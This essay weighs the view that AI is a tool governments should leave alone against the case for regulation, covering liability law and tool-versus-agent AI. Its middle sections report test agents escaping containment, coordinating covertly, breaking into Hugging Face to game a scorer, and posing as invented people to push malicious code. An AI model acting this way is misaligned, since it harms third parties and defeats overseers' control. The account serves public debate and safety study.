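# The view that AI is just a tool governments should leave alone, and the case against it

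## What the position says and who holds it

Some technologists, investors, economists and government officials hold that artificial intelligence (AI) is a tool, that its users should be responsible for what they do with it, and that governments should not restrict the release of finished AI systems to the public. They usually describe AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through most of the economy and leads to further inventions. Electricity, for example, started with lighting and later made the refrigerator and the lift possible. Opponents want at least some limits on what AI developers may release, and when. The disagreement is older than today's AI systems, but in September 2026 it became a public quarrel among the heads of the largest AI companies.

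That month Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the rate at which frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) improve. Mint reported that Sam Altman, who heads its rival OpenAI, endorsed the idea and that President Donald Trump criticised it. A few days later Jensen Huang responded at a conference hosted by the software company Salesforce. Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips the leading AI companies buy in enormous numbers. He called safety "an engineering problem" and said "We don't need any new laws", according to Zee News. He said a company that doubts its own product should hold it back and keep testing, and that it needs no government order to do so because the market wants products that work. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) described a growing rift in the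 industry.

Much of the dispute is about when the law should act. A prior restriction is a rule that a company must meet before release, such as a licence, a required test or an approval. A restaurant faces one if it must pass a health inspection before it opens. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. A diner who gets food poisoning, for example, can sue the restaurant. Many trades are subject to both. People who want AI to be subject only to liability often speak of permissionless innovation, the principle that new products may launch without approval and that the law acts on harm once someone has shown it. For example, anyone can start a blog without a licence, but they can be sued later for libel.

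In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, Thierer, Castillo O’Sullivan and Russell recommended permissionless innovation as the default for AI, with the commercial internet of the 1990s as their model. They wrote the paper for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. *Counterpoint*, an opinion piece in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, likewise argues that permissionless innovation "should be the governing policy for AI technologies".

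### The argument in steps

Advocates rarely set out the whole argument in order, and most of them rely on two or three of its steps. Put together, it runs like this:

1. AI is a tool. People design it and build it, and it serves purposes that people choose.
2. Responsibility for what a tool does lies with whoever uses it.
3. Existing law already covers misuse. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster had help from a computer.
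4. Markets and liability discipline the makers. Customers drop products that misbehave, and courts make companies pay for damage.
5. Restricting release costs more than it saves.
6. So government should not restrict deployment, which means making an AI system available for real use, inside a company or to the public.

In the second step, it can be unclear who "the user" is. If a bank runs an automated help desk, the company that trained the underlying model is the developer, and the bank, which uses the model to provide a service, is the deployer. The operator is whoever directs the system at the moment it acts. That might be a customer typing a request, or the bank itself if the system is working overnight on the bank's instructions. It may be harder to say who is responsible for the help desk than for a hammer, which usually has only a maker and a user.

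The word "tool" is also ambiguous. When Huang says that AI is "ultimately a computing system", he means that people made it out of hardware and software, which hardly anyone disputes. The second step needs the stronger claim that the operator decides what the system does, and Huang's observation does not establish that.

If the stronger claim is false, and some AI systems take steps that their operators neither ordered nor foresaw, only part of the position fails. Operators would not be responsible for those steps, since it makes little sense to blame people for what they could not direct. The claim that existing law covers misuse would also be weaker, because much of criminal law requires that somebody meant to do wrong. But the claim about markets and liability would be largely unaffected. A carmaker whose brakes fail may have to pay precisely because the driver was not at fault, and the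 same reasoning could apply to the maker of a model that does something its operator did not direct. The costs of restriction would not change either.

Gaps in existing law weaken the position even less. A legislature can ban a harmful use that no statute yet forbids and still leave every developer free to release what it likes. Several advocates say they would accept this.

Markets and liability, by contrast, work badly where there is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. A bar that sells drinks until three in the morning satisfies its owner and customers but keeps the family upstairs awake. If harm from AI is often like this, and the people harmed cannot easily sue, then developers have less reason to be careful. That weakens the fifth step of the argument as well as the fourth, because the fifth compares the harm restrictions do with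 the harm they prevent. A required test causes the same delay however careful developers are, but it prevents more harm when they are careless. An advocate who has lost the argument about markets can still maintain that restrictions would be worse, but must now show that they would do a lot of harm or prevent little.

If the comparison fails, little is left to support the conclusion. One possible ground is liberty. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that argument does not depend on weighing costs and benefits. The first step, that AI is a tool, also proves little on its own, because dynamite is a tool and governments license the people who sell it.

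### Four versions

Huang's version sounds the most absolute, but his view is closer to "no new laws yet, and none for AI as such" than to "no new laws". On 17 September 2026, at a meeting on AI that King Charles held in Scotland, he said that AI is a technology on which others build products, and that lawmakers should regulate the products. Healthcare, transport and entertainment already have their own rules. He said authorities should watch for cases where a deployment "goes wrong" and add new laws where they need them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*). He also told CBS News that existing law can police AI and that new rules should wait until a gap is clear (Whiteside, *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation*).

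He does ask a lot of developers. At the Scottish meeting he wanted strict testing in sealed laboratories before anything reaches the public, and compared an AI system to an omelette, a car or an aircraft engine that is not ready for release. The engine is an awkward example for him because aviation authorities certify engines before they carry passengers, which is a prior restriction. Later that month he said that laboratories that cannot control their systems should shut down (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down*, 2026). So even in this version of the position, development should stop at some point, but nobody outside the company has the power to stop it.

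By December 2026 Huang's tone was more conciliatory. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* quotes him as asking for "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards" in the use of AI, and The Standard's *Between hearings, Huang makes return to Nvidia stage* (2026) reports that he praised partnership between government and industry. It is hard to tell how far his view has moved, because he had reason not to argue against government involvement at the time. He had returned as chief executive only on 23 November, eleven days after resigning over a personal scandal, and members of Congress were questioning him that week about the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

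David Sacks, by contrast, would rely on product liability instead of regulatory approval. Sacks chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). On 13 September he replied to Amodei and Altman that they were welcome to slow down, since their companies set the frontier and needed nobody's permission. But he wrote that they should stop asking for a "regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability" (post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). He thought they would be careful anyway because, he wrote in the same post, "You face massive product-liability exposure if your products enable a truly damaging cyberattack" (also quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*). He added that the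 market already punishes models that act in unpredictable or unauthorised ways. He told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

Sacks's argument does not depend on the claim that AI is an obedient tool. It even assumes that models sometimes misbehave, since otherwise the market would have nothing to punish. But it does depend on courts that can make a developer pay, and government has to decide who may sue, for which losses, and what the victim must prove. Under European Union rules that apply from 9 December 2026, standalone software is a product subject to strict liability, so a victim must prove that a defect caused the damage but not that the maker was careless. A person could support this rule and still agree with Sacks about approvals.

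Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, combines Huang's trust in markets with Sacks's trust in lawsuits. He expects users to avoid AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using software or websites) if the agents ignore instructions. He also thinks any lab that neglects alignment, the work of making AI behave as people intend, "will fall behind". He says Meta delayed its Muse model for several months over safety and security, without asking competitors to do the same. He recommends independent evaluators as good practice, but not as a legal requirement.

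Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that policy "should focus on how AI is used, not how AI is built". If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and no legislature writes a separate code for making hammers. Perault thinks that laws against fraud, deceptive trade and civil rights violations already apply to people who commit these wrongs with AI, though prosecutors may need technical training to bring the cases. He also accepts new laws if they address a risk supported by evidence and their benefits exceed their costs. He worries most that complicated rules for model development would leave the market to the firms that already lead it, because a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to such rules and a start-up cannot.

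Narayanan and Kapoor belong in this group only with qualifications. They call their view "AI as normal technology", and they count even electricity and the internet as normal. They describe present AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommend treating it as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They base the prediction on a distinction between inventing a method, building an application with it, and getting people to adopt the application. Each stage has its own speed, and adoption is slow because organisations have to change around a new technology before they benefit from it. Electric motors did little for factory productivity for decades, until owners rebuilt their plants around the production line. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too, with people and institutions in charge throughout and a growing share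 of human work devoted to controlling AI.

From this they conclude that governments should aim at resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. A town with pumps, sandbags and a tested evacuation plan copes better with a flood whether rain or a broken dam caused it. They oppose licences for building powerful AI and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so the developer cannot withdraw them. But they also support a fair amount of regulation, including transparency requirements for the developers of high-stakes systems, duties to report adverse events and protection for whistleblowers. They regard auditing as one of the ordinary ways to keep AI under control. As new and consequential uses of AI appear, they write, "we can and must regulate them". They also do not share the general faith in markets. They cite social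 media as an industry where commercial pressure arguably failed to serve the public and where harm is very hard to trace to a product.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with electricity fits poorly with the slogan that governments should leave a tool alone. Household electricity is subject to wiring codes and inspections, and the utilities that supply it are heavily supervised. Anyone who quotes the two in support of "no new laws" misreads them.

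Officials have moved between these versions. Trump used to favour letting technology companies police themselves, but in November 2026 he told *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not put the United States well behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Vice President JD Vance told developers who believe they are building Frankenstein to stop or, if it is too late for that, to build defences. His first suggestion is Sacks's advice, while building defences is nearer to resilience.

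### Who stands to gain

Most of the people in this dispute have a financial interest in it. Nvidia is one of the biggest winners of the AI boom, and stricter rules could slow its growth. Origo's *Nem látja a világvégét a mesterséges intelligencia miatt az Nvidia vezére* (2026) fairly adds that this does not in itself refute Huang. Nvidia also owns Hugging Face, a site that distributes open-weight models. Meta develops AI and would have to comply with any limits on release. Perault works for a firm that manages investments in technology companies, and its business depends on start-ups of the kind he wants to protect.

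The laboratories that ask for rules have interests too. If compliance is expensive, it burdens the companies with the most revenue least, and a requirement modelled on what Anthropic or OpenAI already does would cost those two little and their smaller rivals a lot. In a July 2026 interview for Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), Huang suggested that some companies invoke safety to get rules that favour them. Sacks calls this "regulatory capture", meaning that regulation is bent to suit the industry it governs. Vance disagrees about Amodei, whose fears he believes are sincere. A sincere view can also benefit the person who holds it, which applies to Huang as much as to Amodei, so the arguments have to be judged on other grounds.

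Critics of the position reply that much of the harm from AI would be an externality, because it would fall on hospitals, businesses and bystanders who never bought the product, and buyers have no reason to consider those losses. They say that developers release systems whose behaviour nobody can yet test thoroughly, so customers cannot judge the risk and courts can act only after the damage is done. They also argue that developers who wait are at a competitive disadvantage, since one who follows Huang's advice and holds back a doubtful product may lose its customers to one who does not.

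## Is AI a tool that its operator controls?

When people call AI a tool, they usually mean that somebody is in charge of it. That can mean that the operator sets the goal, can predict what the system will do, or can stop it. Someone using a hammer can easily do all three, so nobody needs to separate them. The operator of an AI system can often do one but not another. This matters for blame, because people who could not predict a harm may still be to blame for it if they could have stopped the system or should never have started it.

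A fair test of prediction is whether the operator knows the range of things the system might do, even if they cannot foresee each step. Someone who writes a strong chess program cannot foresee its moves, or they would play as well as it does, but they know that it will only ever move chess pieces.

| | Does the operator set the goal? | Can the operator predict what it will do? | Can the operator stop it? |
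|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-driving car | The passenger picks the destination, and the company decides how the car drives | Roughly the route, but not how the car will react to a cyclist | Usually, though the car needs somewhere safe to pull over |
| Chatbot | The user asks the question, and the developer and deployer limit the answers | The topic, but not the wording or the mistakes | Yes, and an answer does nothing until somebody acts on it |
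| Software agent | The user sets the task, and the agent picks the steps | Poorly, if it has many tools and a long time to work | Only if somebody notices in time |

A self-driving car is more of a tool for the company that runs it than for the passenger, who has about as much control as someone in a taxi. A chatbot and an agent can use the same model. A travel company could use the model to recommend flights and leave the booking to the customer, or it could give the model a credit card to book them itself. The model might then cancel a ticket the customer already has in order to buy a cheaper one, and the customer might not find out until they get to the airport. So "AI is a tool" can be true of one product and doubtful of another built on the same model.

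### Do tools carry values?

Philosophers debate a related question, whether an object can be good or bad apart from its use. Joseph Pitt, a philosopher of technology, holds that artefacts are value-neutral and that values belong to people rather than to the things they make. He defended this view in a 2014 essay named after the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". If a bridge contained a value, he argues, someone should be able to point to it in the drawings, but the drawings show only heights, loads and materials. He adds that a design involves so many people's decisions that nobody could identify the values it supposedly holds.

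Pitt was answering an argument that the political theorist Langdon Winner had made famous in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner's best-known example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Robert Moses, who planned them, supposedly had them built too low for buses so that poor and black New Yorkers who did not own cars could not easily reach the beaches. The story is doubtful because, as the sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out in 1999, the parkways were closed to buses anyway.

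A better example of Winner's is the mechanical tomato harvester, developed at the University of California. It cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it profitably. Winner reports that the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. He does not think anyone plotted this. Farmers bought the harvester to pick tomatoes, and its design favoured large farms whatever the buyers intended.

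Pitt could accept every fact about the harvester and say that the values belonged to the researchers and growers. But the tool argument depends on blaming the user rather than the maker, and he would have given that up. If people are responsible because objects are value-neutral, then everyone whose choices mattered is responsible, including the designer.

An AI developer has less control over a model's behaviour than an engineer has over a bridge's height. The developer chooses the training data and the behaviour to reward, but the model may pick up habits from these that nobody chose.

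### Tool AI and agent AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that the most dangerous kind of AI might be avoidable. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected a very capable AI to pursue goals of its own. His counterexample was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it for the driver to follow, change or ignore. He called this "tool" AI and proposed that much more powerful systems could work the same way. Such a system would calculate which action best serves some aim, then describe the action, its likely effects and the alternatives, and leave the decision to a person. An "agent" would make the same calculation and carry out the action itself.

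Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that nobody can check a plan with thousands of consequences at a glance, as a driver can check a route. The program would also have to identify which consequences its user cared about in order to show them. This limits Karnofsky's proposal, since people who cannot judge the advice they receive have only nominal control over the outcome. Still, a system that waits for their approval gives them a chance to refuse.

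Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He accepted that tool AI might be safer but thought agents would outcompete it. A person has to read a tool's advice and act on it, which is slow and costs a salary. A trading firm whose program only recommends trades will lose to one whose program makes them. He also expected agents to become more capable, because a system that can run its own experiments and choose what to look at next learns more than one that only receives the data people give it. So companies would turn tools into agents even if nobody thought this was wise.

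Branwen's argument is weakest where mistakes are expensive. A hospital might pay a doctor to check each prescription, since one bad error would wipe out the savings. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose "normal technology" view the previous section described, similarly predict that poorly controlled AI will be too error-prone to make business sense. But Branwen has been right so far about the general direction. Developers now sell agents, and they train models specifically to work for a long time without help. In its technical report on the incident described next, OpenAI calls such persistence "crucial for solving complex tasks".

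### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of ExploitGym's 898 exercises, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. It intended to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

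Instead, agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to find out why: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at the company and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They were unpaid but used OpenAI's models for free in their analysis, and OpenAI could redact what they wrote.

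The instructions clearly told each agent to use only the flaw named in its exercise and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. But some of the exercises had no solution. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. These 198 made up 22% of the set and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI's agents were not supposed to communicate with each other. Those with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages on a service OpenAI had provided for installing software. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used this message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on its live systems, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded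 four private code repositories. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn from Hugging Face how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. This differs somewhat from most early accounts, which assumed that the agents wanted the answers, and from OpenAI's own account, in which the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer. It was the primary motive for around 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts.

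The researchers inferred the agents' motives from the text that the models generated as they worked through a problem, which may not fully record what produces their behaviour. They also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating, and did not have time to check its classifications closely. Their conclusion is still plausible, because many of the agents had already decided that their exercise was impossible and so would not have expected to find an answer to steal.

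The effort was also unnecessary. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any exercise. They did not submit it because they thought the scorer would read their records and disqualify them for obtaining it improperly. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so they could have received full marks without accessing Hugging Face.

The investigation found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one noted. Another wrote that the attack was out of scope but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so "We should continue." One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A handful considered telling a human, but none did. These findings make it hard to believe that the agents simply followed instructions too literally, or that the AI "didn't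 know it was hacking" and was just completing a task, as Fortune (2026) had reported in July.

OpenAI set the exercises, but many agents stopped working on theirs. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt, because the result might help the rest. It is hard to describe this as pursuing the operator's goal too eagerly, since an agent that gives up its exercise to help others cheat is not pursuing that goal. OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. It had trained the research model to work with other agents, and training had also rewarded some successes that came from going outside the set limits. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to copy it and received the reward.

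OpenAI also did poorly at predicting the incident. It calls the incident the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but some of its elements had appeared before. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open, so it tried to break into the software service to reach the internet. The attempt failed, but it is telling because the task had nothing to do with hacking. By late May agents had reached the internet this way, and an OpenAI team had seen some of them use an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises several such signals that the company missed or did not act on.

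OpenAI could have stopped the agents, but for most of the time it did not know it needed to. On 27 June staff followed a security alert to the agents' activity and advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents overloaded the software service until it failed. OpenAI found that the agents had taken administrator control of the service. It repaired the weakness and restarted its tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again, through a different, previously unknown weakness.

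The attack ended without OpenAI's knowledge. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July. It was able to halt the tests that day, about a week after the attack had ended, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

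### The British tests

A few days later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that agents in one of its evaluations had been acting against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber security challenge on simulated networks, using seven models. In 10 runs, agents took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

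In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the agent nearly succeeded and the outcome depended on human vigilance.

The figure of 10 in 122 does not measure the chance that an agent will misbehave in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters and deliberately given the agents internet access, and neither condition reflects how the public gets these models. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not independent. AISI cannot yet tell how far that agent believed it was in a fictional test.

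This failure differed from OpenAI's because the agents did not break out of anything. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and did not foresee that they would use it to deceive people. It had not told them not to, because it had not been clear that a model with alignment training needed such an instruction. In some runs, faulty instructions had also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But similar behaviour appeared in some runs where the agent had everything it needed, so this cannot be the whole explanation. AISI contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it, but by then it had been going on for three days.

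### Is this just bad containment?

Huang calls safety "an engineering problem", and his view can explain much of this. OpenAI gave its agents exercises with no solution and let them share a login to a service that could carry messages. It turned off the filters, saw warnings and carried on. AISI connected agents to the internet and had nobody watching them as they worked. These were human mistakes, and both organisations have since changed their practices. On this account the incidents, like a laboratory fire, show that safety measures need improving, not that the technology has escaped human control.

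Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more developed version of this view. They object to the idea that safety depends either on a human who approves every step or on a model that reliably pursues the right goals. Between the two are many other methods that engineers have long used for machinery and computer networks. Companies can audit and monitor their systems, add automatic cut-offs, and give each system only the access its job requires. Their essay came out in 2025, before the incidents, but its advice fits them well. For example, an agent that needs to install software can be given access to do so without also being given a place to leave messages for a thousand other agents.

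Some of OpenAI's evidence supports the view that AI is a tool its operator controls. After the July incident, OpenAI repeated the exercises with the instructions and software that its customers get. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. OpenAI also tested a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI ran these tests on its own products, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess them. But they thought the filters missing during the incident would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the incident that an agent sorting invoices for a business is about to attack someone.

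The containment argument is weaker as a promise that containment will hold. OpenAI fixed its first known leak and restarted, but agents found another within two days. The company now advises others to assume that agents may find unknown flaws and that no single barrier will hold. This advice is sensible but hard to follow completely, because one missed gap still leaves a way out. OpenAI is also one of the most expert operators in the world. Ordinary deployers know much less about what their agents might try, although they normally use products with the safeguards left on.

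Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system would have to prove reliable in less important decisions long before anyone gave it access to consequential ones. This reasonably describes how careful organisations adopt technology. A bank will probably let an AI system draft letters before it lets it approve loans. But nobody at OpenAI decided to give these agents access to Hugging Face. The agents took it during the kind of test that is supposed to come before such a decision. The argument still applies when people grant access, but a different defence is needed when a system can obtain it for itself.

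Those who argue that AI can be contained concede that its operator cannot fully predict what it will do. People build sealed rooms with alarms for things whose behaviour they cannot fully foresee, not for tools like hammers, and the better the room, the less they need to foresee. AISI makes the same point when it writes that good containment should not depend on "the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Huang himself demands that laboratories test their systems in sealed environments, which makes little sense if the operator already knows what the system will do.

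An advocate of the position can accept that concession. People manage rivers, horses and employees without predicting everything they do, and AI may be governable in much the same way. But this is a different claim from the hammer comparison, which is persuasive because a hammer does nothing by itself and so is safe in the hands of a well-meaning owner. An agent's safety depends on whether somebody took enough care to build adequate barriers, keep watch and react in time. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". That is compatible with the engineering view, since people who think a problem is solvable still need to know how far they are from solving it.

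### Responsibility without the tool premise

The law has never required people to have complete control over something to be held responsible for it. A dog's owner, for example, may have to pay when it bites someone, even though the owner did not tell it to. An operator can likewise be responsible for an agent without being able to predict what it will do. Some advocates of the tool view fear that this unpredictability would leave nobody responsible, and with reason, since a company could use it as an excuse.

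Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on such defences, cites the case and notes that no defendant is known to have used one successfully.

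California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed somebody from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). The committee explained that this preserves the principle that people are responsible for the harm they cause, however autonomous their tools. Despite the committee's use of the word "tools", a court applying the rule does not need to decide whether an AI agent is really a tool, because a defendant cannot use the answer as a defence.

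Under the law, victims still have to prove their case, and the final text expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill because they feared that courts would exclude such evidence.

Suppose a small company uses an agent to pay its bills, and the agent breaks into a supplier's system to correct an invoice. The company cannot defend itself by saying "the AI did it", but it can argue that no reasonable business would have expected this and that the developer should have known better. So the difficulty of predicting an agent's behavior still matters, because the parties can dispute what was foreseeable. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warns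 that autonomous systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers foresee, which strains the ordinary rules of liability. Published incidents may gradually reduce this strain. After July 2026, a developer would have more trouble claiming that nobody could have imagined an agent breaking into another company's computers.

AB 316 does not fill a second gap, which arises because much of criminal law and parts of defamation law depend on what somebody intended. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face to improve a test score, prosecutors would have an obvious suspect. According to published accounts, nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in, and it is unclear whether the agents have intentions in the sense the law requires. A company that used software could therefore face less legal liability than a rival that used staff.

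In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin treat AI programs as acting on behalf of the people who design, deploy and use them, much as an employee acts for an employer. Since the programs have no intentions as humans do, Ayres and Balkin would have courts apply objective standards instead. A court could presume that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable results of its actions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability, which applies even when no one was careless. The law already uses each of these for humans, whose intentions are often hard to prove. The people and organisations behind the program would have to meet the standard, and they should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one.

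Ayres and Balkin call AI programs "agents", which is almost the opposite of "tools", yet they hold people responsible at least as firmly as Huang or Perault do. They differ on which people are responsible. If AI is like a hammer, the blame naturally falls on the operator and mostly not on the maker. If it is a risky agent, courts have to ask what each party could reasonably have done to reduce the risk. A customer who gives an agent the company's bank password may be careless, and so may a developer that saw the agent go around obstacles in training and sold it anyway. A legislature can therefore make people answer for AI without first believing that they control it, though whether victims could collect from either party is a separate question.

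## Regulating the use of AI or its development

Several parties usually contribute to a harm from AI, and a legislature has to decide which of them to regulate. Rules on use apply to end users and deployers, such as a bank that screens loan applications with a model, while rules on development apply to the model's developer. Most advocates of the tool position want rules on use only.

Whether to regulate users or developers is a separate question from whether the law should act before or after harm occurs. A city that requires employers to check their hiring software for bias before using it is regulating use before any harm. A court that holds a developer liable for a defective model is regulating development after the harm. People who say "regulate use, not development" usually want the law to target users and to act after harm, but someone could hold either of these positions without the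 other.

### The case for rules on use

Perault compares AI models to internet protocols as well as to hammers. These protocols are the technical conventions computers use to exchange data, such as TCP/IP for moving data across networks, HTTP for web pages and SMTP for email. American law put no obligations on the protocols and applied instead to browsers, websites and users. Anyone could build on the protocols, and a person who ran a scam by email was still guilty of fraud. Perault adds that rules about the mathematics inside a model do not protect consumers directly, since a fraudster is equally guilty whether or not the developer has filed paperwork.

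Existing law covers many uses of AI. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) points out that American agencies already act against deception, discrimination and unsafe products, whether or not anyone used an algorithm. For example, a lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons, and in 2022 the federal consumer finance regulator rejected the excuse that a lender's model was too opaque to explain. California holds employers responsible for discriminatory results from hiring software even if they bought it from somebody else.

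ICLE would rely on such laws while evidence accumulates, and would have Congress override state laws on how developers design and train models. It cites a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight as a successful precedent. Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from making rules to protect passengers until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred, and required companies to warn passengers of the risks in writing. But the FAA kept its power to license launches and to enforce safety standards for the general public. Congress was therefore lenient about risks that passengers had accepted, but it kept restrictions that applied before launch to protect people on the ground. This precedent gives little support for leniency where AI might harm people who have not agreed to the risk.

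A model's risk also depends heavily on what people do with it. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) compare general-purpose models with older systems built for a single task. When software predicts which tenants will pay their rent, the developer and the landlord both know what it is for, and a tester can compare its predictions with what tenants did. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to test it against. People can use the same model to write a children's story, which may be unsuitable for children, or a computer program, which may have security holes. These uses have only the model's technical properties in common, such as its size, and those are a poor guide to any particular harm. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that rules normally target what an AI system does and what results.

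They do not exempt developers, though. They would accept rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, if rules on use are clearly impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and if the benefits outweigh the harm. One of their examples is the use of AI to make biological weapons. They compare such catastrophes to nuclear accidents, which are so hard to reverse that the law prescribes in detail how to run a plant.

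### Hazards that come with the model

Critics reply that some hazards exist in a model before anyone decides how to use it. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that if a model has a security flaw, or if attackers can trick it into revealing its training data, products built on it can inherit the weakness. A bank's help desk and a clinic's booking system might then have the same flaw, though their uses are unrelated.

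Deployers can seldom repair such a flaw themselves. Most businesses use a frontier model over the internet, and the developer keeps the parameters. The business can add instructions, filter the answers and limit what the model can access. This often reduces the damage, but the business still cannot see how the developer trained the model, and it cannot retrain the model from scratch. A business with an open-weight model has the parameters, but few people can learn much about a model's behaviour from billions of numbers.

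*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) applies this argument to deception. If training has produced a model that deceives people, its users will generally be unable to tell, and may themselves be deceived. Rules for users would be little help against a model that blackmailed them.

Some hazards arise before an AI system has any customers, as in the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A rule for businesses that buy AI would not have covered those tests, because OpenAI was both the developer and the only user.

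Rules on use also have little effect on people whom the courts cannot reach, such as anonymous criminals and foreign governments. A fraudster is equally guilty whatever the developer does, as Perault says, but the threat of punishment deters only people who expect to be caught. A ransomware gang in a country that will not extradite it has little to fear from a law against ransomware. A rule that makes developers block requests for help with ransomware might slow the gang down, though the gang could still turn to a foreign developer or an open-weight model. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, considers rules on applications broadly feasible but argues that rules on frontier development are hard to enforce because governments cannot easily verify compliance.

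Even the protocol analogy partly supports the critics. SMTP originally had no way to check that an email came from the address it displayed. Spammers and fraudsters exploited this flaw, which spread along with email, and everyone who ran a mail service had to deal with it. Email companies have spent decades adding filters and checks. This does not mean a regulator should have vetted SMTP in the early 1980s, when few people foresaw the problem and a rule might have frozen the design.

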